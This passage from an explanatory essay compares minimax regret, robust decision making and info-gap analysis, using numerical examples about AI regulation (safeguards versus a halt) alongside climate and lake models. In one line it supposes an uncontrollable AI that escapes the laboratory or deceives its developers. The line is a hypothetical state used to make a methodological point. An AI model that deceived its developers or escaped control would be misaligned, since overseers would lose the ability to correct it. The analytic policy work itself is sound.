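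Governments rarely split treatments this way, partly because it means treating people in the same position differently. A more basic problem for dangerous AI is that Manski's calculation assumes one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. A government could halt 30% of its laboratories and put safeguards on the rest, but if AI is uncontrollable, one laboratory outside the halt could cause the disaster.

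### A rejected policy that changes the choice

Suppose someone proposes an emergency programme devoted entirely to defences against uncontrollable AI. It scores 100 if AI is uncontrollable and 0 in the other two states. The best score in the uncontrollable state rises from 40 to 100, so each of the three original policies has 60 more regret in that state.

| Policy | Largest regret without the programme | Largest regret with it |
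|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 70 | 100 |
| Triggered safeguards | 35 | 95 |
| Halt | 60 | 60 |
| Emergency programme | n/a | 100 |

Adding the emergency programme to the list moves a government that follows minimax regret from safeguards to a halt, although no fact about either policy has changed. The programme itself ties for last place, so the government would never adopt it.

Minimax regret breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a choice between two options should not depend on a third that the chooser rejects. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this in 1954 and considered it a serious defect. Expected value and maximin both respect the principle because they give each policy a value that doesn't depend on what else is available.

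According to Manski, the economist Amartya Sen replied in 1993 that such principles are not by themselves a sound basis for judging a decision rule, and that the context of the choice matters. Manski himself argues that a planner wants to do well with the one menu of policies it actually faces, so consistency across menus it will never face is no virtue in itself. He thinks breaking the principle would matter if it led to worse outcomes, and notes that when minimax regret selects a single policy, that policy is never dominated. In the example, the halt is not dominated with or without the emergency programme.

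This is a fair answer for someone whose options are fixed, but it is a weak guarantee, because the option of making no new rule isn't dominated either. Ministers, companies and campaigners can also add to a government's options, and under minimax regret a campaigner who wants a halt can improve its ranking by proposing something more extreme that nobody will adopt.

An official could not solve the problem by refusing to list the emergency programme on the ground that nothing could score 100 in a state where no safeguard works. Any policy that scores more than 65 in the uncontrollable state, and badly enough elsewhere to lose, has the same effect. A worldwide ban with inspectors in every data centre might score 20, 20 and 70, which an informed person could defend. It would raise the largest regret of triggered safeguards to 65, while the halt's would stay at 60. Letting a feasible ban count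 has some merit, since it shows that more could be saved in the uncontrollable state than people had assumed. But the government would then be choosing a halt partly because of a ban it had rejected. A careful analyst would at least publish the result with and without each rejected policy.

### Climate policy with 42 possible worlds

The most developed use of minimax regret on a problem like AI concerns global warming. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) addresses disagreement about both climate models and the discount rate. Climate scientists have several credible models and no agreed way to weight them. Economists disagree about the discount rate, which sets how much less a future cost counts than a present one. At a rate of 7%, $100 of damage in 50 years counts as about $3 today,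 and at 1% it counts as about $61. Part of that dispute is about future economic growth, and part is about how much to care for people not yet born, so the study deals with disagreement about values as well as missing probabilities.

DeCanio and colleagues paired six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, to get 42 combinations. For each combination, they calculated the path of emission cuts that would minimise the total cost of the cuts and of the damage from warming. They compared these 42 paths and a policy of doing nothing, 43 policies in all. The regret of a path is how much more it costs than the best path when a different combination turns out to be right.

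For all nine combinations of assumptions they tried about how expensive emission cuts and climate damage would be, the winning path was one designed for a discount rate of 2%. It was always based on one of the three climate models that predict the most warming from a given amount of carbon, though not always the same one. In seven of the nine cases, the path kept peak warming below 2°C even if the most sensitive of the six models was correct. With their middle assumptions, the winning path's largest regret was 0.273, compared with 44.2 for doing nothing.

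Minimising regret favours a low discount rate because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. In one of their models, doing nothing costs 42% of the present value of all future world output at a 1% discount rate, while the best path costs 3.5%. At 5%, doing nothing costs 0.79% and the best path 0.51%. Cutting emissions sharply therefore wastes little if the high rate is right, while barely cutting them loses far more if the low rate is right.

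DeCanio and colleagues see minimax regret as a way to build consensus. Each person can look up how far the chosen path falls short of what they would have wanted, and the rule keeps the largest shortfall small. This works in the running example if people accept its scores. Under triggered safeguards, someone sure that AI is benign loses 10 points, someone sure that it is controllable loses nothing, and someone sure that it is uncontrollable loses 35. Under a halt, the first two lose 60 and 40. The argument is weaker if the third person puts extinction at −1,000, because then people disagree about the scale of the losses as well as the facts.

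The result also depends on the range of discount rates considered. If 1% is left out, minimax regret selects a path designed for 3%, based on the regrets that DeCanio and colleagues publish for their middle assumptions. Adding rates below 1% would probably shift the choice towards a path designed for a lower rate. DeCanio and colleagues used 1% as an approximation of zero because their optimisation problem has no solution at zero. Minimax regret doesn't need a probability for any discount rate, but somebody still has to decide which rates to include.

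An emissions path is more concrete than general caution because it sets an amount for every year, but it isn't a specific rule. It doesn't assign the cuts to anyone, and a government would still need a carbon tax or a set of limits to carry it out. The planner in the study also fixes the whole path at the start and doesn't revise it as evidence arrives. A list of states for AI is also much more likely to leave out the true one than a list for the climate. The six climate models start from the same equations for the movement of the atmosphere, and scientists have compared them for years, but nobody has six comparable models of what advanced AI will do.

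### States that nobody has listed

Manski and the economist Jeff Dominitz address this problem indirectly in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025, revised May 2026), which is mainly about missing data. In one American election poll from 2024, fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted answered, and 54.4% of those who did preferred Donald Trump. Without assumptions about everyone else, the poll shows only that Trump's support lay somewhere between 0.7% and 99.4%. Polling more people at the same response rate would not narrow that range. Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI built on current machine learning will be better than people at finding credible assumptions to fill such gaps, though they allow that a different kind of AI might be.

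Despite its title, the paper doesn't propose any AI regulation. It mentions that some commentators fear human extinction, but doesn't estimate the risk or compare policies. It also doesn't recommend minimax regret over its rivals, since Dominitz and Manski say that decision theory does not rank expected value, maximin and minimax regret by how intelligent they are. They do make a point that matters for AI policy, which is that intelligence shows in drawing up a realistic list of states. If the list is too short, a planner may reject a policy as dominated even though it would be best in a missing state. If it is too long, the planner keeps policies that good evidence would have eliminated. But Dominitz and Manski admit that "realistic" is also a vague standard.

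In their next paper, *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) try to do better by dropping the assumption that a state is either on the list or off it. Each state s gets a degree of membership μ(s) between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the state is impossible. The degrees don't have to add up to one, so a planner can raise the weight of one state without lowering any other, which isn't possible with probabilities.

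They then multiply by these weights in each of the standard methods. This works badly for maximin. If the uncontrollable state in the running example gets a weight of zero, all three policies score 0 there and tie on their worst score, even though the state was supposed to be impossible. Weighted regret avoids this problem and lets evidence affect the choice again. If losing control scores −1,000 under triggered safeguards, their regret in that state is 1,040, and the halt wins when every state has full weight. When the weight of the uncontrollable state falls below about 0.06, the safeguards' weighted regret falls below the halt's 60, and safeguards win. This threshold is close to the probability of 0.04 at which the choice changed under expected value, so the weight acts much like a probability.

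Dominitz and Manski also add a residual state, r, which stands for everything nobody has thought of. Nobody can know how the policies would score in r, so Dominitz and Manski assume only that a planner can put bounds on how much the scores would differ.

Suppose policy e does better than policy f over the listed states, but e is open to nasty surprises and f is the safe option. Let G be the lead of e in summed welfare, which means adding up μ(s) × [u(e, s) − u(f, s)] over the listed states. In the residual state, suppose f beats e by at least L points and at most H. The residual state then takes somewhere between μ(r) × L and μ(r) × H off the lead. The planner should choose f if even the smaller amount cancels the lead, so the condition for precaution is

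μ(r) × L ≥ G.

If μ(r) × H is less than G, the planner should stay with e. In between, the sums don't rank the two policies, so the planner needs some other way to choose. This turns the precautionary principle into an inequality that a planner can check.

In the running example, e is triggered safeguards and f is a halt. With full weight on each listed state, safeguards total 90 + 80 + 5 = 175 and the halt totals 120, so G is 55. On a scale from 0 to 100 the halt can't beat safeguards by more than 100 points, so the residual state needs a weight of at least 0.55 before precaution favours a halt. That figure assumes the best case for the halt, in which it scores 100 and safeguards score 0 in every version of the unknown state. If the halt scores 40 there, as it does everywhere else in the table, L is at most 40 and the weight would have to be at least 55 / 40, or about 1.4. The condition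 then can't hold, because the largest weight allowed is 1.

Different weights on the listed states change this. If someone gives full weight to the uncontrollable state and half weight to each of the others, safeguards lead by only 10. If a halt would be sure to beat safeguards by 40 in the unknown state, a weight of 0.25 on that state is enough to erase the lead. But Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that adding up weighted welfare over a finite list of states gives the same ranking as expected value, with each weight divided by the total serving as a probability. Full weight on three states amounts to giving each a probability of one third, so people who reject such probabilities have little reason to accept the weights.

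A halt passes the regret version more easily. If the only policies are safeguards and a halt, the halt's largest regret over the listed states is 50, in the benign state. Precaution then favours the halt if μ(r) × H is at least 50, as long as the unknown state can't favour safeguards. This condition uses the halt's largest possible advantage instead of its smallest, so a planner needs only to think that a terrible surprise is possible. A weight of 0.5 is enough if H is 100, but no weight is enough if H is 40.

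Both versions assume that surprises go one way. Dominitz and Manski take this assumption from two other economists, Grant and Quiggin, who wrote that the case for precaution arises when most surprises are unpleasant and one option is more exposed to them. Dominitz and Manski say that if warming may exceed every model's forecast, the earlier minimax regret studies of climate policy, including Manski's, were too optimistic. The assumption makes sense for emissions, since a planet that warms less is familiar and one that warms more is not. With AI, an unlisted state might be a disaster that a halt prevents or one that only AI could have averted, like the state added to the table earlier. If the unknown state could favour either policy by up to 100 points, then L is −100 and the summed version can never favour the halt for certain. Under the regret version, a weight of 0.5 or more gives the two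 policies the same largest regret, so the method doesn't choose between them.

Dominitz and Manski don't explain how to set the weights. They plan to ask real decision makers for their degrees of membership and to find out whether people can use them. An AI regulator who adopted the method now would have to supply a weight for the unknown and a limit on how badly each policy might do in it. Supporters and opponents of a halt would disagree about both numbers.

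## How does robust decision making choose among policies?

Dominitz and Manski have to weight every state before they can compare policies, whereas robust decision making (RDM) leaves such judgements until the end. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it for decisions in which nobody can defend a single forecast. Analysts take policies that people already propose, simulate each one in hundreds or thousands of futures, and look for the conditions under which it fails. Then they revise the policies and simulate them again. *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, by Hall, Lempert and colleagues, compares RDM with info-gap analysis, the other widely used way to test whether a policy is robust.

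RDM grew out of an argument about models that nobody could check. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics at RAND challenged the colleagues who ran its combat simulations to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to give insight, not predictions. People who use RDM think the sceptics asked the wrong question, because a simulation that can't predict a war may still help a navy see which mix of ships would do badly in many versions of it.

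An expected-value calculation starts from agreed probabilities. RDM starts from a proposed policy, looks for the conditions under which it fails, and considers probabilities only afterwards. Two people who can't agree on the chance of losing control of AI may still agree that a particular law fails whenever its tests miss half the dangers.

### From four lists to thousands of futures

In an RDM study, people with a stake in the decision first work with analysts to list the available policies, the uncertainties nobody can control, the measures of success they care about, and the relationships that link all three. A computer model usually supplies the relationships. In the running example, the policies and states are the first two lists, welfare is the only measure, and the table of scores replaces the model.

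The analysts then run every policy in every future. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, illustrate this with Robalino and Lempert's 2000 study of whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as tax carbon. The study simulated energy users who had different preferences and learned about new technologies from each other. The model's 30 uncertain inputs allowed far too many combinations to try, so a search program picked 1,611 that differed as much as possible while still reproducing economic growth and energy use since 1950. Their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

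Robalino and Lempert judged each policy by its regret in each future. A tax combined with subsidies generally had lower regret than a tax alone, except where climate damage was low or new technologies faced few obstacles to spreading. They had studied only a few of the 30 inputs closely, so they used a computer to search the others for a future that would overturn the conclusion, and found none.

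### Which policy succeeds most often?

RDM studies commonly count the futures in which a policy does well enough. The people deciding have to say what counts as well enough. With the fourth state included, in which only AI can avert another disaster, the running example gives these counts:

| Required welfare | No new rule | Triggered safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
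| 40 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 50 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 60 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 95 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

At every requirement up to 90, triggered safeguards succeed in at least as many states as either alternative, and this comparison uses no probabilities. The halt's result depends on the exact requirement, since it ties with safeguards at 40 and fails in every state at 41. The tie also depends on including the fourth state. Without that state, a halt meets a requirement of 40 in all three remaining states, and safeguards meet it in only two.

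Counting ignores how badly a policy fails. If control is lost, triggered safeguards miss a requirement of 40 whether they score 5 or −1,000, so the count is the same. Under expected value and minimax regret, that difference could switch the choice to a halt. Someone who fears extinction could reasonably object that the count leaves out what matters most. Analysts can add a second measure, such as whether humanity survives, and report it separately. Safeguards might then fail on survival if control is lost, a halt might fail on it if the other disaster comes, and the people deciding would have to compare the two failures.

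RAND's analysts often set a limit on regret instead of a minimum level of welfare. With a regret limit of 35, triggered safeguards succeed in all four states, although they still score 5 if control is lost.

### Why does a policy fail?

In a four-column table, readers can see that triggered safeguards miss a requirement of 40 only where control is lost. With thousands of runs and dozens of inputs, analysts need a program to find such patterns. They call this step scenario discovery and use it to describe briefly the futures in which a policy fails.

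A small extension of the running example shows how it works. Suppose AI is dangerous, and welfare under triggered safeguards depends on d, the share of dangers that the tests catch, and e, the share of caught dangers that the safeguards contain:

welfare = 5 + 75 × d × e.

Welfare is 80 if both shares are 1, as in the controllable state, and 5 if either is 0, as in the uncontrollable state. Letting d and e each take the ten values from 0.1 to 1.0 gives 100 futures. Safeguards reach a welfare of 40 in 24 of them and fall short in the other 76.

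The best-known algorithm for scenario discovery is PRIM, the patient rule induction method. It starts with a box around all the futures and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, each time choosing the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the futures still inside. As the box shrinks, this share rises, but the box also excludes more of the failures. The analyst decides where to stop by weighing the share of futures in the box that are failures, the share of all failures that the box contains, and how simple the box is to describe.

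In the example, the policy fails in all 40 futures with d at 0.4 or below, but these make up only about half of its failures. A limit of 0.6 probably gives a more useful description, because those 60 futures include 56 of the 76 failures and only four successes. Among the other 40 futures, those with e at 0.6 or below include the remaining 20 failures and four more successes. The policy succeeds in all 16 futures left over, where tests catch at least 70% of dangers and safeguards contain at least 70% of those.

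This kind of finding could help a government write a specific rule. A rule against deploying any model that fails test T doesn't specify how good T must be. In this example, a test that catches 60% of dangers is usually too weak, but one that catches 70% is good enough if the safeguards also reach 70%. If the required welfare rises from 40 to 50, both thresholds rise to 80%. These thresholds also depend on the formula, and the numbers are invented, so a real regulator couldn't use them to decide what to require.

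### Revising the policy and showing the trade-offs

Triggered safeguards apply only to deployment, so the next version has to cover harm that models cause in the laboratory. Suppose a revised policy requires tests during training and stops both training and deployment if the tests find signs that control would fail. Allowing for the burden of extra testing, the revised policy scores 80 if AI is benign, 75 if it is dangerous but controllable, and 50 if only AI can avert another disaster. If AI is uncontrollable, the policy scores 42 with a timely warning and 5 without one.

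If the warning comes in time, the revised policy reaches 40 in all four states, which none of the original three policies did. The revised policy can still fail if the warning comes late or never, so the analysts would next look for the conditions that produce late warnings. RAND uses the term "signposts" for the signs that analysts monitor under such a plan.

The last step is to show people what they would be betting on. Let w be the chance that the warning comes in time in the uncontrollable state. Leave out the other disaster and keep the chance of a controllable danger at 0.3. Compared with triggered safeguards, the revised policy loses 10 points if AI is benign and 5 if it is controllable, and gains 37 if control would be lost and the warning comes in time. It therefore has the higher expected welfare if q, the chance of the uncontrollable state, is more than

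8.5 / (10 + 37w).

That is 0.18 if the warning always comes in time, 0.30 if it comes half the time, and 0.49 if it comes one time in five. An RDM analyst would give the decision makers a graph of this boundary and let them choose w and q. If the warning always came in time, the revised policy would also beat the halt in every state, so anyone who still prefers a halt must doubt that it always will, which is a narrower disagreement than one about whether AI is dangerous.

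### A lake with an unknown threshold

In *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, Lempert and Collins (2007) tested RDM against rival methods on an imaginary lake. A town gains from development, which adds phosphorus to the water. If the phosphorus concentration passes an unknown threshold, the clear lake suddenly turns cloudy and may stay that way. Each year the lake keeps a fifth of its phosphorus and receives about 0.1 from natural sources, plus whatever the town adds. Above the threshold, the lake also recycles 0.25 a year. The town gains one point for each unit of phosphorus it adds and loses ten for each year that the lake is cloudy.

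The evidence puts the threshold between 0.3 and 0.9, and neighbouring lakes suggest that it is about 0.8. If the town trusts that estimate completely, its best plan, Strategy A, starts by adding 0.31 a year. That brings the concentration to about 0.44 in the first year, which is harmless if the threshold is 0.8. If the threshold is 0.3, the damage is permanent, because even with no further pollution a cloudy lake settles at (0.25 + 0.1) / 0.8, or about 0.44, which is still above the threshold.

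ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a course exercise, rebuilds part of this model and compares Strategy A with a very cautious plan that starts pollution near zero and raises it slowly while the town learns about the lake. It reproduces the original model's main behaviour but not all of its results.

| True threshold | Value of Strategy A | Value of the cautious plan | Regret of the worse plan |
|---|---|---|---|
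| 0.9 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.3 | −311 | −17 | 293 |

If these were the only two possibilities, the town should choose Strategy A only if it were more than 97% sure that the threshold was 0.9. Lempert and Collins treated a regret of 12 or less as good enough. By that standard, the cautious plan succeeds across the whole range of thresholds in the exercise, while Strategy A fails if the threshold is below 0.6. The limit of 12 is arbitrary, though. With a limit of 7, the cautious plan would fail if the threshold were 0.9.

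Lempert and Collins compared expected utility and the precautionary principle with three definitions of a robust strategy:

1. It gives up some performance under the best guess in return for being less sensitive to assumptions.
2. It does well enough over a wide range of futures.
3. It keeps options open.

All three definitions led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust strategies may be better than optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough policies to choose from. They also thought that the robust methods kept the spirit of the precautionary principle while fixing some of its faults. The agreement among the definitions is reassuring, but the lake is an easy case because its main unknown is a single number. The condition about having enough policies matters for AI. In the running example, the revised policy could compete with a halt only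 because somebody had thought of it.

### The worst 1% of climate futures

*What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) used a more realistic model. It started from DICE, a standard economic model of climate change, and added the possibility that warming shuts down an Atlantic Ocean circulation. Four inputs were uncertain: how much the planet warms for a given amount of carbon dioxide, how fast economies become less carbon-intensive, how much a shutdown would cost, and whether warming can cause one at all. Combining eleven values for each of the first three inputs with two for the last gave 2,662 equally likely futures.

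They compared three ways to choose a path of emission cuts:

- **Expected utility** maximises the average result.
- **Limited degree of confidence** maximises β × (average result) + (1 − β) × (average of the worst 1%), where β is the planner's confidence in the probabilities.
- **Safety first** maximises the average result among paths on which the worst 1% average at least some minimum.

The worst 1% replaces the single worst case because the damages have no known upper limit, so the maximin choice would have depended on how many futures the computer drew.

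Under expected utility, emission cuts rise from about 15% in 2015 to 40% in 2100, and the possible shutdown makes almost no difference in the near term. A planner with no confidence in the probabilities, who considers only the worst 1% of outcomes, cuts emissions by more than 20% in 2015 and about 80% in 2100. A planner with intermediate confidence can do much better in the worst futures while doing only slightly worse on average. As confidence approaches zero, a large average loss brings only a small improvement in the worst 1%.

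The two cautious criteria produced the same set of paths. For example, a confidence of 0.8 leads to nearly the same cuts as a minimum of about 62, on a scale where 0 and 100 are the worst and best results with no emission cuts. People who disagree about which criterion is right may therefore be choosing from the same set of paths. McInerney and colleagues did not pick a path, and they left the choice of criterion to policymakers.

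In another run, policymakers learn in 2075 whether warming can shut down the circulation. The news hardly affects planners who maximise expected utility, because a shutdown matters little on average. It also hardly affects planners who look only at the worst 1% of futures, because strong warming makes those futures bad with or without a shutdown. Only planners between these two extremes change their policies much. For one of them, the information is worth about 20% of the world's output in 2005, or around $12 trillion.

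The cautious criteria still need probabilities, because a planner has to know which futures make up the worst 1% and how likely they are. In the running example, let the probabilities be 0.6 for benign AI, 0.3 for controllable danger and 0.1 for loss of control, and use each policy's lowest score in place of the worst 1%. Triggered safeguards have an expected welfare of 78.5 and a lowest score of 5, while a halt has 40 for both. A planner with limited confidence prefers safeguards if β is above about 0.48. A planner who puts safety first and demands a minimum of 10 has to choose the halt. Both planners face the same trade-off, and each has to judge whether raising the lowest score from 5 to 40 is worth losing 38.5 points of expected welfare.

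### Is "good enough" the right standard?

RAND presents RDM as an aid to compromise, but its developers also recommend looking for policies that do well enough in many futures, which is a standard for choosing among them. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this standard, which they call robust satisficing, can be justified. They doubt that a track record could justify it, because the methods are fairly new and the policies take decades to play out.

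Mogensen and Thorstad's argument for robustness starts from the weakness of best guesses. The philosopher John Broome advises governments facing climate change to settle on their best probabilities and maximise expected value. Strategy A shows how this can go wrong. It is the best plan under the town's best guess, but disastrous under a possibility that the evidence doesn't rule out. Mogensen and Thorstad also object that under maxmin expected utility, the choice depends on the most pessimistic prior. A robust policy would do well under most of the priors, or in most of the futures.

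Saying that a policy succeeds in "most" states, however, requires a way to count states. Counting successes in four states gives the same ranking as assigning each state a probability of one quarter and scoring a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The ranking therefore depends on how the analyst divides the future into states. Suppose the analyst splits the uncontrollable state into one in which a model escapes from the laboratory and one in which it deceives its developers. At a requirement of 40, the halt now succeeds in four states out of five and triggered safeguards succeed in three. This breaks the tie between them, even though the split adds no information about AI.

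Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply for analysts who count priors instead of states. If vague evidence supports a set of priors and none of them is the true one, then a count of priors is not a probability. They are unsure how many people this will persuade, because RDM's developers often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that true ones exist. The reply does not work for counting states, which RDM studies do more often, because exactly one state will turn out to be true.

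Robustness also doesn't require satisficing, since an analyst could instead count the states in which each policy is best. In the running example, having no new rule is best in two states and each other policy is best in one, so having no new rule would win. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this method to an election in which each voter names one favourite. Counting satisfactory results is like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

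Counting how often each policy gives the best result can split the vote, as in elections where each voter has one vote. Suppose there are two nearly identical versions of the policy of no new rule. The first scores 100 if AI is benign and 59 if the other disaster comes, and the second scores 99 and 60. Each version is now best in only one state, and all four policies tie. Counting satisfactory results avoids this problem. If a policy must score at least 50 to be satisfactory, each version succeeds in two states, and triggered safeguards still lead with three.

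This argument works only for a fixed requirement, and RDM's developers usually define success by regret. If officials accept a regret of up to 60, triggered safeguards and the halt both succeed in all four states. The emergency programme from the discussion of minimax regret scores 100 if control is lost and, let us say, 0 in the other three states. Adding it raises the regret of safeguards to 95 in the uncontrollable state and that of the halt to 60, so a policy that nobody wants has again changed the result, and only the halt now succeeds in all four states.

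Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed requirement, which they also think fits catastrophes better. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable, people would call that a catastrophe even if they learned that nobody could have prevented it, in which case the regret would be zero.

They tentatively conclude that approval voting may be better than voting for one favourite, but that other voting methods that need no threshold may be better still. The Borda count, for instance, gives points for rank. With two points for first place in a state and one for second, triggered safeguards get 5 points, no new rule gets 4 and the halt gets 3. This avoids any argument over whether 40 or 50 is good enough, although spoilers can affect the Borda count too. When several policies pass a requirement equally often, as safeguards and the halt do at 40, Mogensen and Thorstad suggest choosing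 on other grounds, such as dropping dominated policies. That doesn't break this tie, because neither policy dominates the other.

### What would an RDM study of AI need?

People have proposed using RDM for AI governance since at least 2022. A 2026 project proposal described many probabilistic forecasts and plenty of work on AI scenarios, some meant to explain the risks and some to argue for particular policies. It reported no computational exploratory modelling, which simulates many combinations of assumptions without treating any as the forecast. The proposal suggested an open-source model that think tanks could adapt, or a consultancy to build one for each of them, but acknowledged that most think tanks might be too busy to use it.

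Such a model would have to take a policy and a set of assumptions and calculate the consequences that people care about. The policies are fairly easy to list, such as test requirements, penalties and halts of different lengths. The list of uncertainties is longer but manageable, and would include how fast AI improves, how often tests miss a danger, whether companies cheat, whether work moves abroad, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The outcomes might be economic gains, deaths from misuse, and whether people keep control, and analysts could report them separately for people who value them differently.

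The relationships are much harder to specify. A modeller would have to decide what a company does when a test goes badly while a rival is ahead, how far a halt in one country slows the others, and how rising capability changes the chance of losing control. Robalino and Lempert could discard any combination of assumptions that failed to reproduce fifty years of economic data. An AI modeller could require a simulation to reproduce the growth of computing power and test scores. But no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by escaping human control, so the modeller can't use past data to tell which account of how that would happen is wrong.

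Analysts could run rival accounts side by side, much as McInerney and colleagues included a switch for whether warming affects the ocean circulation. One switch might set whether control fails suddenly or after years of smaller incidents. Comparing the results would show which policies depend on a warning. It would not reveal kinds of failure that nobody had put into the model, because scenario discovery can only sort the futures that the simulation produces. Building a suitable model is also expensive, and many organisations already cannot afford RDM even in better-understood fields.

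Modeling a single rule would be more feasible than modeling everything AI might do. A regulator drafting triggered safeguards could simulate only testing and release, and vary how many dangers the tests catch, how well the safeguards contain them, and how many companies cheat. Evaluators could measure some of these quantities, for example by planting known dangers in models and counting how many the tests find. The regulator could then set a pass mark and check which assumptions it depends on. To decide between safeguards and a halt, the regulator would still need a view on the dangers that nobody knows how to plant.

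## What does info-gap analysis add?

Info-gap analysis is meant for people such as a regulator who lacks the resources to simulate thousands of futures but has a best estimate of how dangerous AI is, and good reason to distrust it. An info-gap is the difference between what people know and what they need to know to make a responsible decision. The analyst works out how wrong the estimate can be before a policy stops delivering a required result, without trying to say how likely the estimate is to be wrong. Yakov Ben-Haim, a professor at the Technion in Israel, developed the method for engineering, and other researchers have since used it to protect a rare species, set monetary policy and plan the inspection of shipping containers.

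### How much error can each policy tolerate?

Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, builds an analysis from three parts:

1. A model that predicts the result of each policy, with a best estimate of whatever is uncertain in it.
2. A family of ever wider departures from that estimate. The departures of size h are all the values within a distance h of the estimate, and h has no upper limit, because nobody knows the worst case.
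3. A required result, the lowest that the people deciding will accept.

In the running example, let c, the chance that AI is dangerous but controllable, stay at 0.3, and let the best estimate of q, the chance that it is uncontrollable, be 0.05. Expected welfare W is 73 − 100q with no new rule, 87 − 85q under triggered safeguards and 40 under a halt. At the best estimate, that gives 68, 82.75 and 40. The robustness of policy a, for a required result r, is

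max { h : W(a, q) ≥ r for every q within h of 0.05 }.

Info-gap analysis measures a policy's robustness, the largest departure from the best estimate at which the policy still meets the requirement. A policy that misses the requirement even at the best estimate has no robustness.

| Required welfare | No new rule | Triggered safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.43 | Any error | Any error |
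| 40 | 0.28 | 0.50 | Any error |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.39 | Fails |
| 60 | 0.08 | 0.27 | Fails |
| 75 | Fails | 0.09 | Fails |

If people require 50, triggered safeguards are the most robust policy, because they still deliver 50 even if q is really 0.43, more than eight times the estimate. If people require 40, the halt is the most robust, because it delivers 40 for any q up to 0.7, the most q can be when c is 0.3. The halt is the single most robust policy only for requirements between about 27.5 and 40. Below that range safeguards also meet the requirement for every possible q, and above it the halt doesn't deliver enough.

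So the choice between safeguards and a halt depends on whether people would accept 40 or insist on 41, which is a value judgement that no evidence about AI can settle. The analysis also assumes that a halt delivers exactly 40, so anyone who asks only that people end up no worse off than under a halt has chosen the halt before doing the analysis.

The halt's unlimited robustness at a requirement of 40 also depends on its score being exact. If the score might be slightly lower, perhaps because some of the work would move abroad, the halt's robustness at that requirement drops to zero, and safeguards become the more robust choice. In Ben-Haim's formulas, any policy with an uncertain outcome has zero robustness at the result expected under the best estimate, and its robustness grows only as the requirement is lowered.

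Extreme scores also cause trouble for info-gap analysis. If losing control scores −1,000 both with safeguards and with no new rule, expected welfare at the best estimate is 32.5 with safeguards and 18 with no new rule. Only the halt then reaches 40, and no option reaches 50.

Ben-Haim adds a counterpart for good surprises, which he calls opportuneness. For a hoped-for result w, it is

min { h : W(a, q) ≥ w for some q within h of 0.05 }.

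Here a smaller number is better, because it means a small error in the estimate could make the windfall possible. If c stays at 0.3, only safeguards could bring 85, and q would have to be about 0.03 lower than estimated. Adding no new rule looks better to someone who hopes the estimate of c is too high. If q stays at 0.05, adding no new rule brings more than 90 when c is 0.05, while safeguards cannot reach 86 at any value of c.

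Ben-Haim also claims that the more robust policy is often more likely to succeed, even though nobody has estimated any probability of success. This is true in the running example when the requirement is 50. Safeguards meet that requirement whenever q is at most 0.435, while having no new rule meets it only when q is at most 0.23. Safeguards therefore succeed in every case where having no new rule does, so they are at least as likely to succeed whatever the probability of each value of q. Ben-Haim proves a similar result for simple economic models in which the requirement is a floor or a ceiling. The result usually fails when the target is a range, such as keeping inflation neither too high nor too low.

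### The innovation dilemma

In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim applies info-gap analysis to what he calls the innovation dilemma. People's current way of meeting a critical need may or may not be good enough, and an innovation looks much better but is far more uncertain. His examples include new vaccination programmes and genetically engineered seeds.

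The extreme cases are easy. People should change a situation that is plainly unacceptable and keep one that is fine. Ben-Haim concludes that the right choice depends on what people need, so neither "always try to improve" nor "if it's working, don't fix it" is a good general rule. In *Managing innovation dilemmas*, Ben-Haim (2019) recommends identifying the outcomes people must have and choosing the option that secures them over the widest range of surprises. In *Info-Gap Theory*, a 2025 talk on the same subject, he described the resolution of the dilemma as "never unambiguous".

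More capable AI fits the description well. A halt keeps the technology people know, while going ahead could bring greater benefits or turn out much worse. Bostrom counts deaths from old age against waiting, and someone who shares that view will call the current situation unacceptable, while someone who thinks present life is good enough will disagree. Ben-Haim's advice to start from one's needs is reasonable, but it leads these two people to opposite policies.

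The dilemma is more instructive when the choice is between safeguards and no new rule. Take an optimist who puts c at 0.05 and q at 0.02. Expected welfare is then 93.5 with no new rule and 87.8 with safeguards, so by expected value the optimist should reject safeguards. But if both estimates are too low by up to h, expected welfare could be as much as 190h points lower than estimated with no new rule, and only 95h lower with safeguards. Ben-Haim shows that when the option that looks better is also more sensitive to error, the ranking reverses at some required level of welfare, which here is about 82. An optimist who needs 85 should therefore choose no new rule, while one who needs 70 should choose safeguards, which meet that requirement with errors of up to 0.19, against 0.12 for no new rule.

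This is probably the best argument that info-gap analysis adds for a specific rule, because it could persuade people who think the rule is unnecessary. It assumes that the two estimates are equally unreliable. If the optimist is sure of c and doubts only q, then at a requirement of 70, having no new rule tolerates an error of 0.24 in q, while safeguards tolerate only 0.21, so the optimist should reject safeguards. Ben-Haim's formulas allow a separate scale for each uncertain quantity, so an analyst can express either view. But someone has to decide how large an error in c counts as much as a given error in q, and people who can't defend a probability may find that choice just as hard to defend.

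### Is it maximin under another name?

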